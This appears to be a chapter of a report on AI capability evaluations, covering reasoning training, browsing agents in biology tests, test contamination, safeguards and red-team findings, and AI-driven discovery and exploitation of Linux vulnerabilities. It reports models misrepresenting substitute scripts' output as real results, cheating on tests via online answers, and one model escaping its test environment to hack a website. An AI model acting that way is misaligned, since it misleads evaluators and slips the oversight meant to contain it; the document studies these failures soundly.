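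OpenAI's later choices suggest that it found reasoning training the better investment for a time. In a September 2025 article, researchers at Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI lists the article in its *AI software progress*.

### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Even a clean measurement of the gain would not show whether reasoning training teaches a model something new or makes it better at finding answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their reasoning-trained versions many attempts at the same problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

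The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more with a large number of attempts. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

The ranking of the base and trained models can reverse when each gets more attempts. Suppose there are two problems, and the base model solves each on 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but narrows what the model tries, so it never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each, while the trained model still solves only the first.

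One objection is that a high score over many attempts can include luck. Answers on the AIME mathematics exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. CTF challenges are a better test in this respect because nobody can guess a long flag.

Another reply is that the limit may come from how researchers choose the training problems. Ordinary training, like R1-Zero's, mostly strengthens what already works some of the time. A curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, could help a model learn to solve harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Yue and colleagues had themselves found that a model can gain new reasoning patterns through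 distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's success in training small models on R1's examples fits that finding.

The CTF results can't settle the argument. GPT-4.5 did not catch up with o3 within 12 attempts, but the ranking might still reverse with many more attempts. GPT-4.5 is also a chat model with a different base from o3's, so its results can't show how o3's own base model would have performed.

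For hacking risk, whether reasoning training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable matters less than it may seem. If a base model would find an attack once in 10,000 attempts and a trained model finds it once in ten, training has cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 1,000. The difference is larger still in biology, because someone who can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one gains little from 10,000 different answers. Raising the quality of the first answer could therefore matter even if the base model could already produce a correct one.

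### An experiment that could separate the causes

A much better test would use two base models of different sizes, pretrained on the same mix of text. The developer would turn each into a chat model and a reasoning model, using the same examples of instructions and tool use. A third version of each would be trained to use tools through reinforcement learning but write only short notes between steps. Comparing this version with the reasoning model would show how much long reasoning adds to training with tools.

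Evaluators would then give all six models the same unpublished tasks and the same tools, and put equal effort into adapting the scaffold to each. They would fix the total number of tokens per task, because a limit on attempts favours a model that uses more tokens on each one. Repeating the tests at several budgets would separate the effect of training from that of extra computing. The tasks would need to include both hacking and open-ended laboratory troubleshooting, because GPT-4.5's results differ so much between the two.

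Even this experiment might not separate the effects of scale and reasoning training into fixed shares. If reasoning training adds 20 points to the smaller model and 40 to the larger one, the extra 20 come from the combination. OpenAI's published results can't show whether this happens, because they don't include a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5's base. The loss figures suggest that neither o1 nor o3 was built on it. V3 and R1 provide part of the comparison, but only for one base model and without the matched training in tool use.

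Judging by what DeepSeek spent on R1, the extra reasoning training need not be very expensive for a developer that already has two suitable base models. Training on long tasks with tools would cost more than training on short problems.

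## Deep research and ChatGPT agent: biological risk tests with web browsing

A web browser can give a model facts that were missing from its training data. A larger base model may contain more knowledge of biology, and reasoning training may help a model use the knowledge it has, but neither can supply those missing facts. OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025, searches for pages, reads them, adjusts its search when it finds something unexpected, and links its answers to their sources.

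A reasoning model with a browser can keep track of what is still missing, choose the next search and check whether the sources agree. With a search engine alone, the user has to work out what to search for next. Suppose a home brewer wants to know why a yeast keeps dying before fermentation finishes. The supplier's data sheet might give the alcohol level that the yeast tolerates, and an old thesis might explain that a lack of nitrogen lowers that level. Neither page has the whole answer. OpenAI trained deep research on browsing tasks, including some with a known answer and others for which a second model graded the response against a rubric.

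Published information about dangerous organisms can be scattered, and gathering it takes time and expertise. Browsing agents could remove that obstacle, but they would help a novice much less if the main difficulty is practical laboratory skill.

### Deep research with and without a browser

OpenAI tested deep research with its browser on and off. The table shows the results for the released version.

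| Test | Without browsing | With browsing | Questions already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 68% | 72% | No |
| WMDP, hazardous biology knowledge | about 87% | 90% | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 27% | 28% | Only as multiple choice |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so four points is only two or three questions. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that browsing added seven points, or about four questions, to o3's score and nothing to o4-mini's. If browsing raises the score, some of this supposedly unpublished knowledge must be online, or a model can piece it together from published papers.

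OpenAI used 1,520 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a published multiple-choice test. o1 and o3-mini had already scored 86%, so browsing had little room to raise the score.

The ProtocolQA result is more surprising because the faulty procedures in the questions are based on published ones, so a model with a browser could in principle find the original and compare the two. Yet browsing added only one point, and deep research stayed well below the median scientist's 42%. Either the model seldom found the original, or the questions were still hard once it had.

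On SecureBio's virology questions, the pre-mitigation version of deep research scored 62% with browsing, 21 points above GPT-4o. The questions had never been published, so OpenAI attributed the benefit of browsing to useful information the model found online rather than to leaked answers. But o1 had scored 59% in December, so most of the lead over GPT-4o did not depend on browsing.

### What experts saw, and "on the cusp"

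Experts from Signature Science noticed a bigger change than the test scores suggest. They had earlier tried to design new weapons with o1, and they worked through 31 such scenarios with the pre-mitigation version of deep research. They found that o1 had been good at collecting relevant knowledge, while deep research could connect separate sources and apply the ideas in a new way. They still rated none of the scenarios High or Critical, because the model could not give answers that were both new and technically workable.

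OpenAI rated deep research Medium in biology, for the same reasons as o1. But it wrote that several of its tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to gain this ability in the near future, and it repeated the warning for o3 and o4-mini in April.

The evidence for the "on the cusp" statement was mixed. Deep research beat 80% of PhD-level experts on the tacit knowledge test, but scored 14 points below the median scientist on open-ended ProtocolQA. A separate group of experts judged that the model would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat. The statement was therefore partly a forecast, based on how quickly earlier models had improved.

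### How browsing spoils a test

A model with a browser can look up the answers to a published test, which raises its score without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. Evaluators call this contamination. They used to worry mainly about answers in the training data, but removing those doesn't help if the model can find them online during the test.

The clearest example comes from hacking, where competitors often publish write-ups of old capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, including the flags. Given 12 attempts at each professional challenge, deep research solved 70% with browsing and 47% without. When OpenAI read the logs, it found many runs in which the model had taken crucial steps, or the flag itself, from a write-up. It removed those runs and recalculated the success rates for a single attempt.

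| CTF level | All runs with browsing | After removing runs that found hints or answers |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The corrected rates were within the margin of error of the rates without browsing, so browsing gave no clear benefit. The rates fell so far that roughly half or more of the successful runs at college and professional level must have involved a hint or a published answer.

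Browsing could still help an attacker. OpenAI had checked that every challenge could be solved offline and had installed the necessary software in advance, but someone attacking an unfamiliar system might need to look up how it works.

Contamination probably affected a biology result too. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3, with browsing and without refusal training, scored 43% on open-ended ProtocolQA, one point above the median scientist and higher than any other model had scored. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported a lower score for o3 after further work to remove contamination, and every model was again below the median.

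The effect is much smaller on large public quizzes. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, the agents found a copy of the question and its answer on Hugging Face, a site for AI models and datasets. One agent worked out its own answer but submitted the published one after seeing that the two differed. Blocking Hugging Face reduced accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, which would change the score on the whole test by only about half a percentage point.

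But blocking one site does not remove every copy. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each test's release, and scores on two of the three tests fell. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for both complete answers and weaker clues, such as pages that describe a test or give the context of a question. Across six public tests, they found that contamination could raise scores by up to 4%.

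The best way to avoid contamination is to use questions that have never been online, as OpenAI did for tacit knowledge and virology. For tests with some public material, it began blocking sites that contain answers and building classifiers to estimate how much contamination had affected the scores. However, new questions take a lot of work to write, a list of blocked sites can miss copies of the answers elsewhere, and a classifier may miss partial hints. For o3's CTF results, OpenAI took the simplest approach and published only the scores from runs without browsing.

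### When is looking something up cheating?

Turning the browser off can also make a test misleading, because a person planning to misuse a model would leave it on. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, December 2025) addressed this problem using logs from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI counts a solution as contaminated if the agent used information that the evaluator did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real situation. By this standard, GPT-5 cheated in three runs on the Cybench hacking challenges and o3 in one, by finding the answers online. CAISI's *Background* to these findings adds that the evaluator's intent matters here, not the model's, because the aim is to find out whether the score measures the right thing.

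One way to apply this is to ask whether the page would exist without the test. A CTF write-up would not, and an attacker could never find an equivalent for a company's private network. A paper describing a laboratory method would exist anyway, so finding it is part of the ability a biology test should measure. Timing can also matter. When a model has to fix an old software bug, the real fix may already be online, but a programmer facing the bug when it was new could not have copied it.

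A good score from legitimate searching does not prove uplift either, because a novice can use a search engine without an AI model.

### ChatGPT agent and the High designation

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3. It combines deep research's skills with a visual browser for clicking and typing on websites, a terminal for running code, and access to a user's files in services such as Google Drive. A month earlier, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, the level at which they could give meaningful help to novices with basic training.

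ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology, and it did so from the agent's release. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that recent improvements each looked minor but could together bring a model to the High threshold.

OpenAI's own tests showed little improvement over o3. ChatGPT agent had the highest score on open-ended ProtocolQA but was below the median scientist. It did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and on tacit knowledge it scored below the 80% that experts reached when OpenAI used their most common answer to each question. Signature Science again found that the model gave no significant help with designing threats that were new, workable and dangerous.

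SecureBio found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff tested a version of the agent without refusal training and judged it about as good as o3, but better at tasks that required finding and analysing several sources. They considered some of these abilities qualitatively new and particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. The agent correctly answered four of ten questions from World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

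This result favours the agent somewhat, because SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended mainly on searching the literature. The sample is also small. A model with o3's average success rate would get at least four of the ten right about one time in 20, so the result could be luck, though that is unlikely. The agent failed on 15 hard virology questions, just as o3 had.

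On tasks with tools, the agent almost always got a perfect score for writing code to design DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique. It partly succeeded at a task about getting around a control on access to pathogens, and avoided an error that had usually stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a protein design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

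OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. Its answers to questions approached expert level, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks. The experts expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, since these groups already had laboratory experience. Some of its mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

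The evidence suggests that browsing and tools mattered more here than better reasoning. The agent scored close to o3 on OpenAI's hacking and AI research tests, and SecureBio saw an improvement mainly where reading many sources helped. However, OpenAI had also changed the model's training, so these results can't isolate the effect of browsing. The size of the improvement mattered less for the High designation than the starting point, because OpenAI already thought its models were close to that level.

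### A trial with novices

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people without a biology background answer questions about creating a known biological threat. Each participant took a one-hour quiz using search engines and other ordinary resources, then another with the agent available. On a quiz about a toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On a quiz about a bacterium, the average was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

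These results are good evidence that the agent did not have a large effect on quiz scores. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only large effects, so it could easily have missed a modest one. More importantly, the purpose was to test the safeguards, and participants used a near-final version of the product, so the trial doesn't show what a novice could do with a version without them. In Anthropic's planning trial, where people had 12 hours and a version of Claude 3.7 without its safeguards, scores roughly doubled. A written quiz also doesn't measure laboratory skill, which requires a wet-lab trial.

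### The safeguards

Because OpenAI treated the agent as High, it had to add stronger protections before release. It trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical instructions on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier screens all of the agent's traffic for conversations about biology, and a reasoning model examines those and can block a response. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answer. Checking tool calls matters because a browsing agent may find dangerous material on a web page.

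No check is reliable by itself. In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96% of biology conversations. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer dangerous cases. It also reviews suspicious accounts and can ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. Its analysis of how someone might make a weapon suggested they would need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice a pattern.

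The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, each of which worked on many different requests, and OpenAI fixed all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three weaknesses that got past some but not all of the protections. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who evaded that monitoring could get past much of the protection. It still considered the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way.

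In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. Teran also asked how quickly the company would detect persistent misuse and how it would vet the researchers it planned to give a less restricted version.

### Research agents and web access in 2026

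Newer results fit SecureBio's finding that agents are strongest when the answer depends on published work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments, and evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented protocols were enough, and worse on a task that required new reasoning about biological data.

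Scores on World-Class Biology have also risen. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that the June 2026 model scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5 and more than any human expert. SecureBio's biologists found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, scored only 62% but was better at rebuilding biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. On the same six tasks, it reached 83% of the published performance and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69%. These results are for complete agents, so they don't show how much browsing contributed.

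OpenAI also treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology, and relied more on unpublished laboratory data to test it. In one test with web search, the model had to predict how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.6. In another test, about a well-studied human protein, OpenAI hid only the results for less-studied variants, because a model might already know the others.

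A model can still find clues to the answers when a test is offline. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting on the test computer contained "single_true".

Government evaluators now set web access separately for each kind of test. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI runs coding tests fully offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI allows these sites because agents had used the web for legitimate purposes, such as reading documentation, and blocking everything could make a capable model look weak. It also states the rules in the prompt and uses AI models to search the logs for violations,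 and people check what the models find.

Clear rules are not enough, since models sometimes break them. In 2026, UK AISI measured cheating on CTF challenges. Its definition of cheating, quoted by CyberScoop, covers any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut, including searching online for the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability.

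Web access during tests has also become a safety problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a hacking test (Willison, 2026). Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since built to detect when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the model's next action, ends the test and alerts a person.

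## How o3 found a Linux kernel vulnerability

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its High level in cybersecurity, based largely on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and simulated networks. Five weeks later, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, now catalogued as CVE-2025-37899. His post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), gives the set-up and most of the counts, so readers can separate the model's work from his.

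### Two connections, one session

The flaw was in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. ksmbd lets other computers open files over a network using SMB, the protocol behind Windows shared folders. Because ksmbd takes requests from other machines and runs inside the kernel, which controls the whole machine, a memory error there can be much more serious than the same error in an ordinary program.

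CVE-2025-37899 is a use-after-free bug. A program frees memory when it has finished with it, so that other code can use it. In a use-after-free bug, some part of the program keeps the old address and goes on using it, even though the memory may now hold other data. The program may crash, or it may read or change data that it should not touch.

When someone logs in to ksmbd, the kernel creates a session that points to a record of who the user is. Newer versions of SMB let a second network connection join an existing session, and the kernel may then handle requests from both connections at the same time. If one connection logs off, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish, then frees the user record. It does not wait for the other connection's requests, which may still be using the record.

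The log-off code waits, frees the user record and then clears the pointer to it, which looks safe if only one connection is using the session. To spot the mistake, a reader has to know that two connections can share a session and consider what happens when their requests overlap. The kernel counts the requests using a session, but it did not count those using the user record inside. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry for the flaw, gives the same basic cause. Kernel developers fixed the flaw by removing the freeing step from the log-off code, so the record now lasts as long as the session does.

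### Testing o3 on a bug Heelan already knew

Heelan had already found another use-after-free bug, CVE-2025-37778, while reading ksmbd's code by hand. It was in the code that handles logins through Kerberos, a system common on company networks. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail*, the login code frees the old user record and relies on another function to supply a new one, but that function can return without doing so. Heelan thought he could explain the bug to a colleague in ten minutes, which made it a reasonable test for a model, neither trivial nor extremely hard.

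He wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automatic bug-finding system, so he tried to choose the code by a rule that such a system could follow. He took the code that handles session set-up requests and the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He added the code that receives requests and closes connections, because without it the model would have had to guess how ksmbd had prepared the data. The result was about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

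The prompt asked for use-after-free bugs, explained what ksmbd does and what an attacker could reach, and urged the model to report nothing rather than a false bug. Heelan had not checked whether this advice helped, and compared it to saying a prayer. o3 had no tools or scaffold, so it could read and think about the code it was given but could not look at the rest of the kernel, run anything or test its answer. Heelan sent the same request 100 times.

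o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 runs. Heelan counted 66 runs in which it found nothing wrong and 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, which he does not explain, though a run with more than one report could account for the difference. Anyone working through the output would have read three or four false reports for every true one.

o3 found the bug in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. If o3 and Claude 3.5 were equally good at finding this bug, a gap as large as 8 to 0 would occur in only about 7 of every 1,000 such comparisons (p ≈ 0.007, Fisher's exact test). If o3 and Claude 3.7 were equally good, a gap as large as 8 to 3 would occur in about one comparison in five (p ≈ 0.2). So o3 was very probably better than Claude 3.5 on this bug, but its two- to threefold lead over Claude 3.7 could easily be luck.

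Even the stronger result concerns only one bug. Running a model 100 times measures how reliably it finds that bug, and the models might rank differently on another. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Claude 3.5 is a chat model but is also older than o3 and from a different company. Heelan's post does not specify whether Claude 3.7 used extended thinking.

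### The larger test and the new bug

Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens, and ran it another 100 times. If o3 could handle this much code, a bug-finding system could simply give it whole files.

o3 did much worse, finding the Kerberos bug only once, and a fall from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.03). But one of the other reports described a bug in the log-off code that Heelan had not known about. Willison (2025), in a note on *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, counted this as one success in 100 runs.

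Heelan put the ratio of true reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He didn't publish separate counts of false reports and empty runs for the larger test, but two true reports in 100 runs would fit that figure. People who could tell which reports were right were scarcer than computing power. At o3's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, reading the code 100 times cost roughly $100, plus the price of the answers.

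### How much of the work was Heelan's

Heelan made the search far easier than looking for any bug in all of Linux. He chose ksmbd, where he had already found bugs, from a kernel of some 40 million lines. He told o3 which type of bug to look for. In the smaller test, he stopped at a call depth of three because that covered everything relevant to the Kerberos bug, and a system without prior knowledge of the bug could not have picked the depth that way.

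Heelan also supplied part of the idea behind the log-off bug. In his background notes, *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, he told o3 that the server can process connections concurrently. The notes did not mention the less obvious half of the idea, that two connections can share a session.

A commenter on the post objected that the new bug closely resembled the Kerberos bug Heelan was testing with, and that Heelan himself had discovered the new one while reading through wrong answers. Both bugs do free the same user record too early, which limits what the experiment can show about unrelated bugs. But Heelan had not given o3 the Kerberos bug as an example, so the resemblance doesn't explain how o3 worked out the new one.

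The commenter also argued that language models do not reason about code. Heelan replied that he was making no claim about that, and found it more useful to think of a model as something like fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones break it. On this view, a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if there is a reliable way to check its output.

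o3 also caught a mistake in Heelan's own repair. He had proposed fixing the Kerberos bug by clearing the pointer immediately after freeing the record. The log-off code already did exactly that and was still unsafe, because another connection can use the record in the short gap between the two steps. Heelan had relied on shared sessions in an earlier ksmbd bug, yet he saw the problem with his fix only when he read o3's report.

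Heelan then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos bug. Some recommended the same inadequate fix, while others explained why it would fail. He concluded that he would "in theory" have done a better job with o3's help, but with so many false reports, he might not have read the good ones closely enough to notice the flaw.

### What OpenAI's tests had missed

This doesn't show that OpenAI rated o3 wrongly. A model could be rated High if it automated both finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities. o3 did part of the finding, but an expert chose the code beforehand and sorted the reports afterwards, and Heelan did not present a working attack. He thought o3 would not replace expert researchers but could make them significantly more productive.

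OpenAI's tests were poorly suited to detecting that kind of help. Someone solving a CTF challenge knows there is a flaw to find, but o3 had to notice a mistake in code that the ksmbd developers believed was correct. CTF challenges also give no credit for a lead that an expert could follow up. An automatic grader would have marked o3 as failing Heelan's larger test, but the test led him to a new vulnerability.

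Test results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs would have only about an 11% chance of finding it at least once in the 12 attempts OpenAI usually allowed.

CTF challenges were harder in another respect, because they require a working attack, while Heelan asked only for a written explanation. A 59% score on professional CTF challenges therefore cannot be compared directly with a 1% success rate on the log-off bug.

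### Earlier finds and the flood of false reports

Language models had found real flaws before o3. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an agent from its Project Zero security team and Google DeepMind, had found a memory error in the database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, with tools for exploring code and running tests. Google gave it recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes. So a chat model with good tools and a well-chosen starting point could already do something similar to what o3 later did without tools.

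In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems had to find and fix flaws with no human help. The systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the code. The average cost was about $152 per task. The contest showed that software could do some of the checking that Heelan had done by hand. However, most teams combined language models with fuzzing and other established methods, so the results don't isolate what the models contributed.

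Many people who used chatbots to look for bugs did not check the results. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used download tool, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI slop and that only about 5% of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

AI-written bug reports then improved quickly. ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from the nonprofit that runs the Let's Encrypt security service, describes them as mostly slop in 2025 and mostly worth reading in 2026, although they are still often wrong about how serious a bug is.

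Better models are part of the reason, but people also began using them differently. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* contrasts the systems of 2025, which mostly read code and commented on it, with newer agents that improve an attack by trial and error. Heelan's experiment used o3 in the older way. Aardvark, which OpenAI announced in October 2025, is one of the newer agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it reads the whole codebase, writes and runs tests, and tries to confirm each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before a person sees it.

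### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Heelan's next major experiment used agents with tools, and he described it in January 2026 in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a new flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Heelan then asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to turn the flaw into working attacks under six combinations of goals and defences.

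GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 together produced more than 40 different attacks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most took under an hour, and a full run of 30 million tokens with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 a little over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran alongside it.

The false reports that had dominated the o3 experiment were no longer a problem, because an attack is easy to check. If it is supposed to start a program that JavaScript cannot normally start, the test is whether the program starts. Heelan expected that this kind of work would soon be limited by how many tokens an organisation could afford rather than how many hackers it employed.

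He cautioned that QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the agents got around its defences through gaps specialists already knew about. He was also less sure about the later stages of a break-in, such as moving through a company's network undetected. An agent can practise an attack on a copy of a program as often as it likes, but on a live network one wrong move can end the operation.

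Heelan also thought that testing models on CTF challenges, artificial environments and old vulnerabilities showed little about whether they could attack well-defended software. He asked AI companies to test their models on the Linux kernel and Firefox, using very large numbers of tokens, and to publish how many working attacks resulted, even if there were none.

### The 2026 models

The companies published results of this kind within months. Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model try to exploit flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and that Mozilla had since fixed. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. This difference was much larger than the one Heelan had measured between o3 and Claude 3.7. The introduction of reasoning training cannot explain it, because both Anthropic models are reasoning models.

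Models also did better at finding vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, including one type he said he had never found before.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a test very close to the one Heelan had asked for. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single $1.2 million run of an automatic system on the Linux kernel. Some agents picked promising code, others looked for flaws in it, and others tried to reproduce each flaw, exploit it and write a patch. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that the agents picking code narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel. That is more than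 200 times as much code as o3 had read at once, although these agents did not have to read it all together.

| Stage | OpenAI's October 2026 run |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in a test machine | 1,724 |
| Working exploits for taking full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents reproduced about 75% of the possible flaws. In Heelan's smaller test, only about 22% of o3's reports were true. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the agents left people much less sorting to do.

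All 948 flaws require an attacker to have some access to the machine already, whereas ksmbd takes requests over a network. The flaws are still valuable, since hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable exploit, according to OpenNET. OpenAI's average cost was $1,279 per flaw. Twenty-one of the exploits worked in a more tightly protected set-up that Google uses for one such contest.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) compares this with a July run in which GPT-5.6 Sol found 166 such flaws for $513,690. The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, so the bigger budget alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The newer model was probably the main cause, although OpenAI may also have improved the software around it.

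How much depends on that software is still in dispute. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published by the internet registry APNIC, describes trying to repeat one of Mythos Preview's best-known finds, a 1998 bug in the OpenBSD operating system, with weaker models in a workflow that tests every suspicion by running code. But the programmer who wrote the article had also introduced the bug, and pointed the workflow at the faulty code. As in Heelan's experiment, knowing where to look removes much of the difficulty.

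Memory errors are also easier to check for than logic bugs, because they usually cause a crash that software can detect. A logic bug, such as one that lets a booking site's customer cancel someone else's reservation, may not cause such a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of looking for logic bugs with language models and found that the simplest methods worked best.

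The models also miss many flaws. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that their 446 findings included 121 distinct issues after Echo removed repeats and false reports. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, and one was found by all three. The models may be good at finding different flaws, but chance could also explain much of the lack of overlap. o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 runs out of 100, so two runs of o3 would seldom both have found it.

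### More flaws than people can fix

By the summer of 2026, many maintainers had too many genuine reports. Willison (2026) recorded in *51 posts tagged "ai-security-research"* that the file-copying project rclone went from about 20 security reports in ten years to more than 40 in a month. Its maintainer found about 75% of them worth looking into. The yearly release of the PostgreSQL database was two months late, mainly because of AI-reported flaws.

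*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email. Each report included a way to reproduce the bug, and the maintainer noticed no false ones. The project is one person's hobby, but its rules called for fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

The Linux kernel had the same problem on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". The vulnerability count overstates the danger, because kernel developers give a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. Even so, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*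 (Antipov, 2026) reports that kernel developers now fix AI-found bugs publicly and withhold only the exploit details.

Secrecy had become harder to maintain anyway. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and confirmed that it put sites running WordPress and Drupal at risk. The PHP project planned to release the fix on October 22. Word leaked on October 20, so the project released the fix on October 21, but Willison noted that attacks had been circulating since the night before. He also recorded a case in which a website began receiving probes about ten minutes after a developer had shared a patch for discussion.

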